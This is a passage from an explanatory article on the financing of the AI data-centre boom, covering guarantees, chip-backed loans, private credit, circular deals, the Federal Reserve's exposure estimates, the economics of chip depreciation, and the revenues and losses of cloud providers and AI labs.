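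Actual projects use the same parts on a larger scale. The developer Nexus secured $15.6 billion of construction finance for data centres in Texas that Anthropic will use, with Google providing credit support, according to The Irish Times' *Will the US's gigantic $3.8tn bet on AI backfire?* (2026). In August 2026 Nvidia gave a guarantee of up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio that SB Energy is developing and OpenAI will rent. Nvidia has to pay if a tenant becomes insolvent or misses payments and doesn't make them up. Cape Fear Advisors report that the guarantee takes effect as each lease begins and shrinks over 20 years.

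Real deals can also go wrong in more ways than the invented one. Some leases let the tenant leave early or give up part of the space, which makes the rent less certain. The rating agency KBRA considers this a particular concern when a building has only one tenant. Guarantees have conditions, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel expects lawsuits over credit supports that fail to pay out when lenders need them.

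### Loans secured on chips

The example left out computing equipment, the most expensive part of a data centre. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that it makes up about two-thirds of the $8.2 billion cost of a typical 200-megawatt training campus. That share is a little below the BIS's rule of thumb, but it still leaves lenders with collateral that loses value quickly.

Suppose a neocloud buys $2 billion of chips, borrowing $1.5 billion that it must repay in equal parts over four years. After two years, it still owes $750 million when its main customer leaves. The lender seizes the chips and sells them for $600 million. The neocloud's owners lose their stake first, and the lender loses $150 million.

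Lenders protect themselves by asking for faster repayment or a guarantee from a stronger company. Chip makers often guarantee the resale value of chips that secure a loan, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese account of the Fed's findings. If the chip maker had guaranteed a price of $700 million, it would pay $100 million and the lender would lose only $50 million.

The value of such a guarantee depends on why the old chips are worth less. If the chip maker has brought out a much better chip, its sales are probably rising and it can easily afford to pay. If companies want less computing power, its sales will be falling just as lenders ask for their money. Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee in Ohio covers rent instead of chips, but a general fall in demand would weaken it in the same way. The most Nvidia could owe under that guarantee is about two and a half times the combined cash from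 operations of the chip makers in the St. Louis study in an average quarter.

Broadcom, another chip designer, has made a similar guarantee to an investment partner, promising to cover up to $29 billion of a customer's payments on leased AI equipment over five-year terms. The amount at risk rises as the partner installs the equipment and falls as the customer pays, according to extracts from company filings compiled by Hudson Labs.

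Borrowers tend to use secured loans when ordinary bonds become too expensive. Barr said in his speech of 16 November 2026 that the cost of capital had risen significantly for the weaker firms, which were turning to more complex, asset-backed loans. SpaceX also used off-balance-sheet financing, with a $32 billion debt deal in November to fund access to chips.

### Private credit

Private credit funds buy much of the riskier debt. They lend money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals, and those investors bear the loss if a borrower defaults. Many of the loans never trade on a public market, so outsiders may not learn that one has gone bad until the fund lowers the value it reports for that loan.

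Lenders can stop supplying this money even if no borrower defaults. Some of the riskier data-centre debt is held by business development companies, American funds that lend mostly to smaller firms and often sell their own shares to the public. According to 樊, the Fed found that these funds' share prices had fallen, that investors were withdrawing more than they put in and that some funds were limiting withdrawals. The Bank of England reported that some private credit funds had become choosier about data-centre deals.

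This is a problem for projects that need a new loan to pay off an old one. The data centre in the invented example could repay its banks only because someone bought its bonds. Moody's has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans that fall due between 2027 and 2029, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. Even a project whose tenant pays every month could default if its loan falls due when it can't get a new one.

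### Take-or-pay contracts

A take-or-pay contract with a lab can support borrowing much as a lease can. Oracle has a $300 billion contract with OpenAI, and Protos describes how hyperscalers turn such long contracts into collateral. The lender then relies on money that OpenAI has promised to pay Oracle over many years.

If demand disappoints, the lab pays for capacity it can't sell, and its shareholders bear the loss. If the lab goes bankrupt, the loss passes to the company that sold the capacity, which has already bought the chips and may have leased the building from someone else. That company must find another customer, probably at a lower price, and any loss it can't absorb falls on its lenders. A company with an enormous order book can therefore still be in danger if most of the orders come from one or two customers that have yet to make a profit. The law firm Quinn Emanuel also expects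 disputes as buyers try to get out of these contracts.

### Circular financing

A supplier that invests in its own customer can report results that look better than its underlying business. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of new shares in a lab, and the lab spends that money on the chip maker's products, which cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker gets its $10 billion back, reports a gross profit of $7 billion and owns part of the lab.

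If the lab then fails, the chip maker writes off $10 billion of shares, but overall it has lost only the $3 billion it spent making the chips. For a very profitable supplier, this can be a cheap way to win a customer.

Other people may lose much more. Shareholders may have valued the chip maker on the assumption that it would earn that $7 billion every year. Lenders may have taken the chip maker's investment as a sign that the lab was sound and lent it money. A landlord may have built a data centre for the lab. Barr counted more than $100 billion of such investments, but that figure is a poor guide to how much could be lost, because it leaves out what others lent or built because of them.

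A chip maker can achieve the same effect by guaranteeing a lab's loan, without paying anything at first. The guarantee lets a lab that could not otherwise borrow get a loan, which it spends on the chip maker's products. Business Standard reports fears of a "Bank of Nvidia" at the centre of many such deals. These deals are not a sham if the lab later finds enough customers of its own. Suppliers have long given credit to buyers, and a supplier may know better than a bank which buyers are likely to succeed.

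### The Federal Reserve's count

The Fed published its twice-yearly *Financial Stability Report* on 13 November 2026, using information up to 28 October. For the first time, the report included a section on how companies are financing data centres (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). The Fed added up the commitments of seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) and estimated borrowing across the wider industry.

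| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leases that the seven companies have signed but not begun | more than $1 trillion |
| The seven companies' take-or-pay contracts and guarantees | more than $2 trillion |
| Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, up to October | more than $680 billion |
| Outstanding public debt for advanced computing | more than $1.1 trillion |
| Exposure of the largest US bank holding companies | close to $1 trillion |

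The $680 billion is about five times the debt that borrowers issued for advanced computing in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31% of the bonds that non-financial companies with good credit ratings issued in 2026, up from less than 6% three years earlier. An investor who buys a broad selection of new corporate bonds is now investing heavily in AI, perhaps without meaning to. The Fed could not calculate total borrowing exactly because so much of it is through private credit.

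Press accounts disagree about whether the seven companies' ordinary debt had passed $800 billion by the second quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reported that it had. Barr said in his speech, as quoted by Richter, that it "is expected to exceed $800 billion before year's end", which suggests that it had not yet done so. Barr's wording is the better guide because it comes from inside the Fed. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reported only that the second-quarter figure was below $1 trillion, which is consistent with either version.

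The Irish Times added $800 billion of debt to $3 trillion of other commitments and described the total as $3.8 trillion "invested". The Fed warned against adding the two, describing its figures for leases, contracts and guarantees as "not directly comparable" with debt on the balance sheet. Those figures are undiscounted, so a dollar due in 15 years counts as much as a dollar due tomorrow.

In the invented lease, 15 years of rent at $90 million a year comes to $1.35 billion, more than the building cost. But at an interest rate of 6%, the tenant would need to set aside only about $874 million today to make all the payments. The tenant also gets to use the data centre for those 15 years, and might be able to rent it to someone else.

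Cape Fear Advisors, a newsletter publisher, tried to reproduce the Fed's $3 trillion figure from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion: $1.14 trillion of leases, $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, and $115 billion of guarantees for other companies. The guarantees are only about 4% of the total, or 7% with Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, which was made after mid-2026, the date of the Fed's figures. The largest single item is $707 billion of Alphabet contracts for supplies, energy and content, and at least the content may have little to do with AI. The Fed has not published its own breakdown, so the match is approximate, but it is close enough to show that most of the $3 trillion is for things the companies have agreed to buy or rent for themselves.

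Other central banks have reached larger totals. The European Central Bank counted $4.5 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies (the Fed's seven plus Anthropic), nearly four times the amount it had found in 2025. That total probably counts some computing power twice, because it includes both Anthropic's commitments and those of suppliers such as Amazon. The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' exposure at more than $4 trillion.

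The $1 trillion of bank exposure is also broad, covering large technology companies, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit funds and electric utilities. Only some of it depends on AI, but it includes risks that are hard to see from outside. Suppose the private credit fund in the invented project had borrowed $100 million from a bank and had no other assets. The bank would lose that $100 million when the lab defaulted, even if it had never lent to a data centre. The Fed nonetheless described the banking system as sound and resilient, and it tests large banks' exposures every year.

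For the same report, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed 23 people at banks, broker-dealers, investment funds and advisory firms in September and October. It asked which shocks could threaten financial stability over the next 12 to 18 months. AI was the most common answer, cited by 87%, up from 50% of the 20 people surveyed in the spring. A broad fall in the price of risky assets was next, cited by 52%, up from 35%.

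The 87% represents only 20 people. They named dangers without estimating how likely each one was. Their concerns about AI included AI-assisted cyberattacks and complex financing as well as disappointing earnings, according to Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*. The survey shows that professional investors had become much more alert to AI, but not how many of them expected a bust.

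### Who would absorb the losses

The Fed says large technology companies with links to weaker firms may absorb losses in a downturn and so protect the rest of the financial system. It says the links may also leave the large companies far more exposed to a downturn than their balance sheets suggest.

In the invented project, the guarantee moved a $300 million loss from the insurer and the credit fund to the hyperscaler. Whether that makes the system safer depends on whether the hyperscaler can pay. It could easily cover one guarantee of this size, but a hundred would cost it $30 billion if they all came due together. That could happen, since one slump in demand for computing power could bring down many labs at once.

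Barr is not very worried about direct losses, because the debt behind the boom is still limited. The figures partly support this view. The data-centre builders in the St. Louis study were generating about $790 billion a year in cash from operations, close to the total debt of the Fed's seven companies. The two groups differ somewhat, but profitable companies can manage a debt of about one year's operating cash.

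That reassurance applies mainly to the largest companies. Neoclouds and AI labs have no advertising business to fall back on, and their lenders depend on guarantees or on the resale value of chips. Barr's argument could also soon be out of date if borrowing keeps growing at its recent pace.

He was more concerned about investors who buy shares with borrowed money. Suppose a hedge fund has $100 million of its own and borrows $300 million to hold $400 million of AI shares. If the shares fall by 10%, its holdings are worth $360 million and its own money shrinks to $60 million, so its holdings go from four times its own money to six times. To get back to four times, it has to sell $120 million of shares and use the proceeds to repay debt. Those sales push the price down further, and other funds then have to sell too. Barr called this a self-reinforcing fire sale. Schroeder reports that borrowing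 by hedge funds was at its highest since the Fed began collecting the figures in 2013.

Barr added that complicated financing can make a sell-off worse, because investors who cannot tell where the losses are may sell everything that might contain them. He also said there may be no bust, because demand for AI might make full use of everything now under construction "and then some", according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*.

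Lenders to the hyperscalers are also protected by the companies' ability to cut investment. Almost all of the hyperscalers' operating cash now goes into investment, so a company under pressure can free up money for its debts by buying fewer chips, though this would probably slow AI progress. Leases and take-or-pay contracts limit how far it can cut, because it must pay for that capacity whether or not it wants it.

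## Can revenue pay for the spending?

An investment pays for itself if it returns its original cost plus what the investors could have earned elsewhere. For an asset that earns the same amount every year until it wears out, the test is:

yearly cash needed = investment × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

Here r is the yearly return investors require and L is the asset's life in years. Banks use the same formula to set fixed-rate mortgage payments.

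The four hyperscalers expect to spend about $740 billion in 2026. Suppose investors require a 10% annual return, three-quarters of the money goes to chips and other equipment, and the rest goes to buildings that last 20 years. The table shows the results in billions of dollars a year. The last column assumes that half of revenue goes to running costs such as electricity and staff.

| Life of the chips | Cash needed from chips | Cash needed from buildings | Total cash needed | Revenue needed |
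|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 146 | 22 | 168 | 336 |
| Three years | 223 | 22 | 245 | 490 |

These figures cover one year's spending. If the companies spend another $740 billion in 2027, they will need the same amount again on top.

The formula also assumes that a chip earns as much in its last year as in its first. If rents instead fall by 20% a year, chips that last five years must bring in about $209 billion in their first year and $86 billion in their fifth. Owners then need most of their customers early, even if the chips keep working.

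### How long do the chips stay useful?

The cash needed each year depends more on how long the chips last than on the required return. Raising the return from 10% to 15% would add about $27 billion a year, while cutting the chips' life from five years to three would add $77 billion.

Amazon has told investors that its servers and network equipment recover their cost in about three years, while its data centres last more than 30, according to ot.gr, a Greek business news site. (The Greek verb for "recover" can also refer to depreciation, but Amazon has depreciated its servers over five or six years, so payback is the likelier meaning.) If a server earns a third of its cost every year, Amazon's annual return is about 20% if the server lasts five years, about 13% if it lasts four, and zero if it lasts three.

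The companies assume fairly long server lives in their accounts. Microsoft and Alphabet lengthened the depreciation period for servers from four years to six in 2022 and 2023, and Meta moved to five and a half years in 2025. Amazon instead shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of development in AI.

Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers in November 2025 of inflating their profits by using long depreciation periods. He argued that companies should not be lengthening the assumed lives of their equipment when Nvidia releases new chips every year or two. He estimated that the hyperscalers would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers' depreciation periods of four to six years match how long they use the chips,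 and that its A100 chip, released in 2020, was still in heavy use.

An old chip can still be worth running after a better one arrives. Suppose a chip costs 50 cents an hour to run, and its rent falls from $3 an hour to $1 when the better chip arrives. The owner still makes 50 cents an hour by keeping it on, down from $2.50. So Burry could be wrong about when companies switch chips off and still be right that the chips earn too little in their later years. If electricity is scarce, though, owners may scrap old chips early to free power for newer, more productive ones.

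Chip rental prices give evidence for both sides. Renting an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, cost as much as $8 an hour at the height of that year's shortage and often less than $3 by 2025. But CoreWeave's chief executive said in late 2025 that when a customer's contract for H100s ended, another customer rented them at 95% of the original price.

Computing power was still scarce in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of it under short-term deals. Anthropic says in its prospectus that this capacity costs "significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Such a shortage keeps the value of old chips high. Their owners will find out how long the chips stay useful only when new ones are easy to get.

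### What the clouds earn

Cloud revenue is growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2026 it rose by 39% to $46.0 billion at Amazon Web Services (AWS), by 48% to $33.2 billion at Microsoft's Azure and by 103% to $30.7 billion at Google Cloud, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Across the whole cloud market, Synergy Research Group found that growth had sped up for 12 quarters in a row and that AI services now account for about a third of sales.

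Together the three clouds were bringing in about $157 billion a year more revenue than a year earlier. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet spent about $337 billion on capital assets in 2025. Under the return test, with the same illustrative inputs, they needed about $153 billion of extra yearly revenue to justify that spending if chips last five years, so they narrowly passed. If chips last three years, they needed $223 billion and fell well short.

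The comparison is rough. It compares cloud revenue with spending that includes Amazon's warehouses and the chips Google uses for its own search engine, which makes the test too hard. On the other hand, some of Google Cloud's growth came from one-time sales of its own chips to other data-centre operators, and some equipment bought in 2026 was already bringing in revenue by the third quarter.

The test gets harder in 2027. To justify their 2026 spending of about $590 billion, the three companies would need about $268 billion of additional yearly revenue if chips last five years, or $391 billion if they last three. Their combined cloud revenue, now growing by 56% a year, would have to grow by 61% in the first case and 89% in the second. AWS may fall short even if chips last five years. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, projects that AWS will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Growth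 of 40% would add about $74 billion of revenue in 2027, but Amazon would need about $100 billion to justify its 2026 spending. The same growth rate would add just over $100 billion in 2028, but by then AWS would also need to justify its 2027 spending.

Meta has no comparable cloud business, so none of this applies to it. It has to recover the cost of its chips mainly by improving its advertising, and outsiders cannot separate that effect from everything else that influences advertising sales. ot.gr reports that Meta's shares fell after its mid-year results partly because its new AI products had not yet brought in much revenue of their own.

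### Who owes the backlogs?

Cloud companies cite their order backlogs, the value of services customers have signed up for but not yet received, as evidence that the revenue will come. Google Cloud's backlog nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 to $462 billion, according to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology news site. The three big cloud providers had a combined backlog of more than $1.6 trillion by the second quarter, to be delivered over an average of five to ten years, according to 中财网's *AI基建万亿美元订单托底 云厂商分化加剧* (2026), a brief Chinese market report. That would bring in $160 billion to $320 billion a year, compared with the roughly $440 billion a year the three already earn.

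Much of this depends on two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), the newsletter AIStockWire's tally of AI computing contracts, attributes $730 billion to OpenAI and $672 billion to Anthropic. The 89% is their share of the contracts the newsletter could find, counted at maximum value, not of the cloud companies' backlogs, which also include a great deal of ordinary business.

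Judging by the published contracts, that second share is roughly 40% of the three clouds' backlog. OpenAI has promised Microsoft $250 billion, and Anthropic has promised it $45 billion. The two labs have together promised Amazon $248 billion, and Anthropic has promised Google $121 billion, which brings the total to $664 billion. The true share could be several points higher or lower, because the contracts and the backlog figures have different dates and the labs have already used some of the capacity.

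Anthropic's spending commitments appear harder to cancel than OpenAI's. AIStockWire counts $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, though Anthropic can leave some of them if the supplier commits a serious breach. OpenAI has not published the cancellation terms of most of its contracts. At current run rates, the commitments in AIStockWire's tally equal about eight years of revenue for Anthropic and about 15 for OpenAI.

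### What the labs earn

Estimates of Anthropic's sales used to rely on company statements and unnamed sources. Its IPO prospectus, which it amended twice in November 2026, gives much more reliable figures, although those for 2026 are unaudited. All columns in the table except the last are in billions of dollars. The first-quarter figures are the half-year figures minus the second-quarter figures.

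| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Operating profit or loss | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 | 7.3 | −8.1 | $0.63 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.3 | −1.7 | $1.41 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | +1.0 | $2.06 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 10.0 | −0.6 | $1.70 |

Anthropic's revenue was higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, but revenue growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Compute costs rose by nearly 80% in the third quarter because of the $5.0 billion of short-term capacity, and the company returned to an operating loss. That loss included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company's own adjusted margin, which excludes such items, fell from about 19% to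 15%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

Anthropic's sales picked up again in October, when its run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). The run rate had passed $65 billion during the summer, so much of the third quarter's growth seems to have come early in the quarter. According to press reports, the run rate was expected to reach $100 billion by the end of the year, which would require growth of about 11% a month in November and December.

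Anthropic's accounts show a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but about $94 billion of that did not come from running the business. Anthropic had raised money by selling notes that convert into its shares. As the shares rose in value, so did the amount it owed the noteholders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

Anthropic's cash figures are far better. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) calculates that its free cash flow was about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026, because its operations brought in $3.93 billion and it spent only $482 million on capital assets. Anthropic has hardly needed its investors' money so far. At the end of June it still had $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the most striking fact in the document.

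Anthropic's computing commitments now total $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). If Anthropic keeps spending 59% of its revenue on compute, as it did in the third quarter, it will need about $120 billion of revenue that year, roughly 50% more than its October run rate. It could reach that, since it has been growing at 47% a quarter. If it doesn't, its savings and the share sale together give it more than $200 billion to draw on. The larger risk is in later years, when the payments are bigger and growth is harder to predict.

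OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its revenue rose by about half to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, so it was spending roughly two dollars for every dollar it earned. These figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors, which Jin reports on in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The documents are unaudited, and the operating loss is not the same as cash burn, since it excludes some costs and doesn't reflect when OpenAI pays its bills.

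The trend is a little more encouraging. The same figures imply that costs rose by about 25%, half as fast as revenue. If both rates continued for another year, OpenAI would break even. Its sales would by then be nearly $50 billion a quarter, so this calculation is more useful for showing how far OpenAI is from breaking even than as a forecast.

OpenAI's run rate shows why audited figures are useful. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the company put its run rate at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. The lower figure fits the quarterly results. Growth of 50% a quarter is about 14% a month, and at that pace $10 billion in sales for the quarter implies a run rate of about $45 billion in September and $52 billion in October.

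The best full-year evidence is OpenAI's 2025 financial statement, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the statement shows revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which also owns a large stake in OpenAI.

In principle, both labs could raise prices or win many more customers. Only about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI began showing ads to non-paying users in February 2026 and said in August that the ads were on course to bring in $1 billion a year, which is small compared with its losses. It has also been cutting its model prices to win business customers from Anthropic, so competition may pass much of the savings from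 cheaper computing on to users.

### Counting each dollar once

Adding the labs' revenue to the clouds' revenue would overstate what customers pay for AI. Anthropic made 48% of its sales in the first half of 2026 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). On these sales, the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Fees to such partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, when they were tiny, which suggests the partners keep up to about a third of what these customers pay.

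Suppose a bank pays Amazon $100 to use Anthropic's models. Amazon keeps a $35 fee. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the $35 as a cost, then spends $55 on computing power from Amazon. Anthropic has reported $100 of revenue and Amazon $90, but the bank has paid only $100.

The simplest fix is to count only what customers outside the chain pay, which here is the bank's $100. The $90 is still useful for judging whether Amazon's data centres are earning enough, and the $100 for judging whether Anthropic can afford to keep paying Amazon.

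Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may invest up to $15 billion more. A test of whether revenue can pay for AI spending should exclude any of this money that Anthropic spends on Amazon's cloud, because it is investment returning to Amazon as revenue.

Comparing a lab's revenue with its costs gives a good idea of how much circular funding matters, although nobody can trace individual dollars. Anthropic's revenue covered its operating costs in the second quarter of 2026 and very nearly covered them in the third, so its payments to cloud providers mostly came from customers rather than from its suppliers' investments. OpenAI's revenue covered less than half of its costs in the third quarter. Investors, some of whom are also its suppliers, paid the rest.

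The labs also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes all sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian report. Subtracting the $2.7 billion of fees would lower Anthropic's first-half revenue by about 17%. A similar cut to its third-quarter revenue would leave about $14 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion.

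### How much revenue does the industry need?

The consultancy Bain & Company and the research firm Gartner (2026) both published estimates in the autumn of 2026 that found a gap of trillions of dollars. Bain's estimate appears in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026).

| | Bain | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| Spending assumed | $1.5 trillion a year by 2031 | About $7 trillion in total, 2026 to 2030 |
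| Revenue needed | $6 trillion a year by 2031 | $8.5 trillion in total through 2030 |
| Basis | Capital expenditure is a quarter of revenue | Revenue covers the spending, financing costs and a 12% return |
| Revenue expected | Up to $2 trillion a year from fairly familiar products | At most $3.6 trillion in total |

Bain bases its estimate on the share of revenue that cloud providers usually spend on capital assets, which is about a quarter. It expects consumer products to bring in $200 billion to $400 billion a year by 2031, business use $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion, and search and advertising $100 billion to $200 billion, according to ITPro's *Here's how AI could pay for itself* (2026). That would leave a revenue gap of $4 trillion at the top of these ranges and $4.7 trillion at the bottom. Of the $4 trillion, $2.7 trillion would have to come from new products in fields such as drug discovery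 and materials, and the rest from robots, simulations and self-driving vehicles.

The return test gives a smaller figure than Bain's $6 trillion. If spending rises in equal steps from $740 billion in 2026 to $1.5 trillion in 2031, chips last five years, and the other inputs are unchanged, data-centre owners would need about $2.4 trillion of revenue in 2031. Their customers include labs, which must also cover other costs. If the labs spend 59% of their revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, end customers would have to pay about $4 trillion. Bain's figure is therefore on the high side, but even the more lenient return test requires about twice the revenue that Bain expects from familiar products.

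Gartner's test is also severe because its $8.5 trillion exceeds the whole $7 trillion of spending, so owners would apparently have to recover nearly all their costs by the end of 2030. At that point, a chip bought in 2030 will still have most of its working life left, and a building will have decades. Under the return formula, with Gartner's 12% and the later spending spread evenly, owners would need about $3.1 trillion of cash by the end of 2030. That requires $6.3 trillion of revenue if running costs take half of revenue, and $3.9 trillion if they take a fifth. Gartner's forecast of $3.6 trillion falls short in both cases, but a modest error in the forecast could account for the gap in the second.

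Gartner's forecast may be too low. The company expects spending on rented AI computing infrastructure to reach $66 billion in 2027 and $174 billion in 2030, according to InfoCom's *Η Gartner προειδοποιεί για χάσμα μεταξύ επενδύσεων και εσόδων στις υποδομές AI* (2026). Anthropic alone has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Either Gartner's category leaves out much of what the labs rent or the market has already outgrown the forecast.

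Gartner expects that if spending continues at the planned pace, owners will reach a 12% return at the end of 2032 at the earliest, and more than $3.5 trillion of assets will be at risk of write-downs by 2030. It also predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by then.

Both estimates assume that companies will spend as planned. If revenue disappoints, companies will probably spend less, and the revenue they need will fall too. A year earlier, Bain estimated that they would need $2 trillion a year by 2030, based on spending of about $500 billion a year. The required revenue has since tripled because planned spending has tripled. These gaps are better read as a reason to doubt the later years of the plans than as losses already made.

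### Will demand keep up?

Optimists can point out that the labs' revenue is growing much faster than their costs. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its compute costs less than quadrupled. The case is weaker for the clouds, whose revenue rose by 56% in the year to the third quarter, while the four hyperscalers' capital expenditure rose by 83%. This gap is not necessarily a bad sign, because spending has to come before revenue, but the optimists are relying on cloud growth speeding up further.

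They also argue that demand exceeds supply, and the high price of short-term capacity supports this. But that demand depends on the buyers' finances. Investors fund more than half of OpenAI's spending, and if they pulled back, part of the shortage could disappear even if ChatGPT kept all its users. Some of Anthropic's sales may also be insecure, because other developers pay for its models' answers to train competing models. Anthropic is trying to limit this, and Asianet Newsable notes that it has not disclosed how much revenue is involved.

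Ordinary business customers are harder to assess. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from 950 a year earlier, and about 250 of them spent more than $10 million. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much, even after accounting for those who left. This increase suggests that customers find the product useful.

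Surveys of businesses are less impressive. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit. That share had not grown since the year before, although the share of large companies expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40%. Analysts at the bank Barclays estimated that businesses spend only 5% of their IT budgets on AI, and attributed strong server sales to memory prices rather than a rush into AI, according to ITPro's *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (2026). The lack of growth in the share of companies reporting a profit effect is harder to view optimistically than the 5% figure, which could mean that AI spending has room to grow.

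One explanation is that the gains are real but small. Suppose a company with $1 billion of operating profit spends $5 million on AI tools and saves $8 million of its programmers' time. That is a good purchase, but it raises profit by only 0.3%, and a manager answering a survey might well report no effect. Many such purchases could support the labs' present revenue. But to pay the industry $4 trillion or $6 trillion a year, customers would need gains large enough to show clearly in their accounts.

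## How long could spending keep growing, and what would stop it?

The four hyperscalers could probably fund another 80% increase in spending in 2027, but not a further 80% increase in 2028. The table projects their spending at two growth rates, starting from the $740 billion they expect to spend in 2026. The last column projects the cash that the large data-centre builders take in from their operations, starting from roughly $790 billion a year and assuming 20% annual growth. All figures are in billions of dollars.

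| Year | Spending at +80% a year | Spending at +30% a year | Operating cash at +20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 740 | 740 | 790 |
| 2027 | 1,330 | 960 | 950 |
| 2028 | 2,400 | 1,250 | 1,140 |
| 2029 | 4,320 | 1,630 | 1,370 |
| 2030 | 7,770 | 2,110 | 1,640 |

If spending grew 80% a year, the four companies would need about $380 billion of outside money in 2027, nearly $1.3 trillion in 2028 and $6.1 trillion in 2030. American companies, including banks, have lately sold around $2 trillion of bonds a year in total, so the four would have to raise almost two-thirds of that in 2028. If outside investors supplied $500 billion that year, spending could grow by at most 23%. Even $1 trillion would allow only 61% growth, with nothing left for dividends.

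Growth would have to slow even if AI succeeded. Spending of $7.8 trillion in 2030 would equal about a quarter of today's US GDP of roughly $32 trillion. If AI made the US economy 10% larger, the extra output would be about $3.2 trillion, less than half of the four companies' spending.

Electricity sets a similar limit. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $8.2 billion for a 200-megawatt campus implies about $41 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $7.8 trillion would buy roughly 190 gigawatts of data centres in a single year, while the United States uses about 480 gigawatts on average. Some of the sites would be abroad, and newer chips may cost more per watt, but neither would make that expansion realistic.

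Growth of 30% a year looks much easier to finance. The companies would need about $860 billion of outside money over the four years to 2030, and they raised more than $300 billion from bonds in the first eleven months of 2026. Finding customers would be harder. Under the return test used earlier, with chips that last five years, spending in 2030 alone would require about $960 billion in additional yearly revenue. The three big cloud businesses together now bring in about $440 billion a year.

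Most forecasters already expect growth to slow by more than this. In June 2026, analysts on average expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend just over $1 trillion in 2028, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026). The five companies are on course to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, so the forecast implies growth of only about 12% a year. Bain's $1.5 trillion for 2031 implies about 15%. But analysts have been far too cautious before. About six months earlier, they expected less than $600 billion for 2028.

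When growth in hyperscaler spending slows, sales can fall at companies further up the supply chain. Suppose chip factories can make 100 units a year and demand grows by 80%, from 100 to 180. The factories need machines to make another 80 units. If demand then grows by 30%, to 234, they need machines for only 54 more. Chip sales are still rising, but orders for chip-making machines have fallen by about a third.

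### What could turn slower growth into a fall

The table lists six financial conditions that could cause a spending downturn. Its readings come from company accounts, the Bank of England and the *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities.

| Condition | Sign to watch | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
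| Higher interest rates | Government bond yields | The Bank of England reported the highest levels for over a decade in some countries in the first half of 2026, followed by a small decline |
| Shareholders resist negative free cash flow | Free cash flow, and share prices after results | About −$45 billion at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta combined in the third quarter of 2026 |
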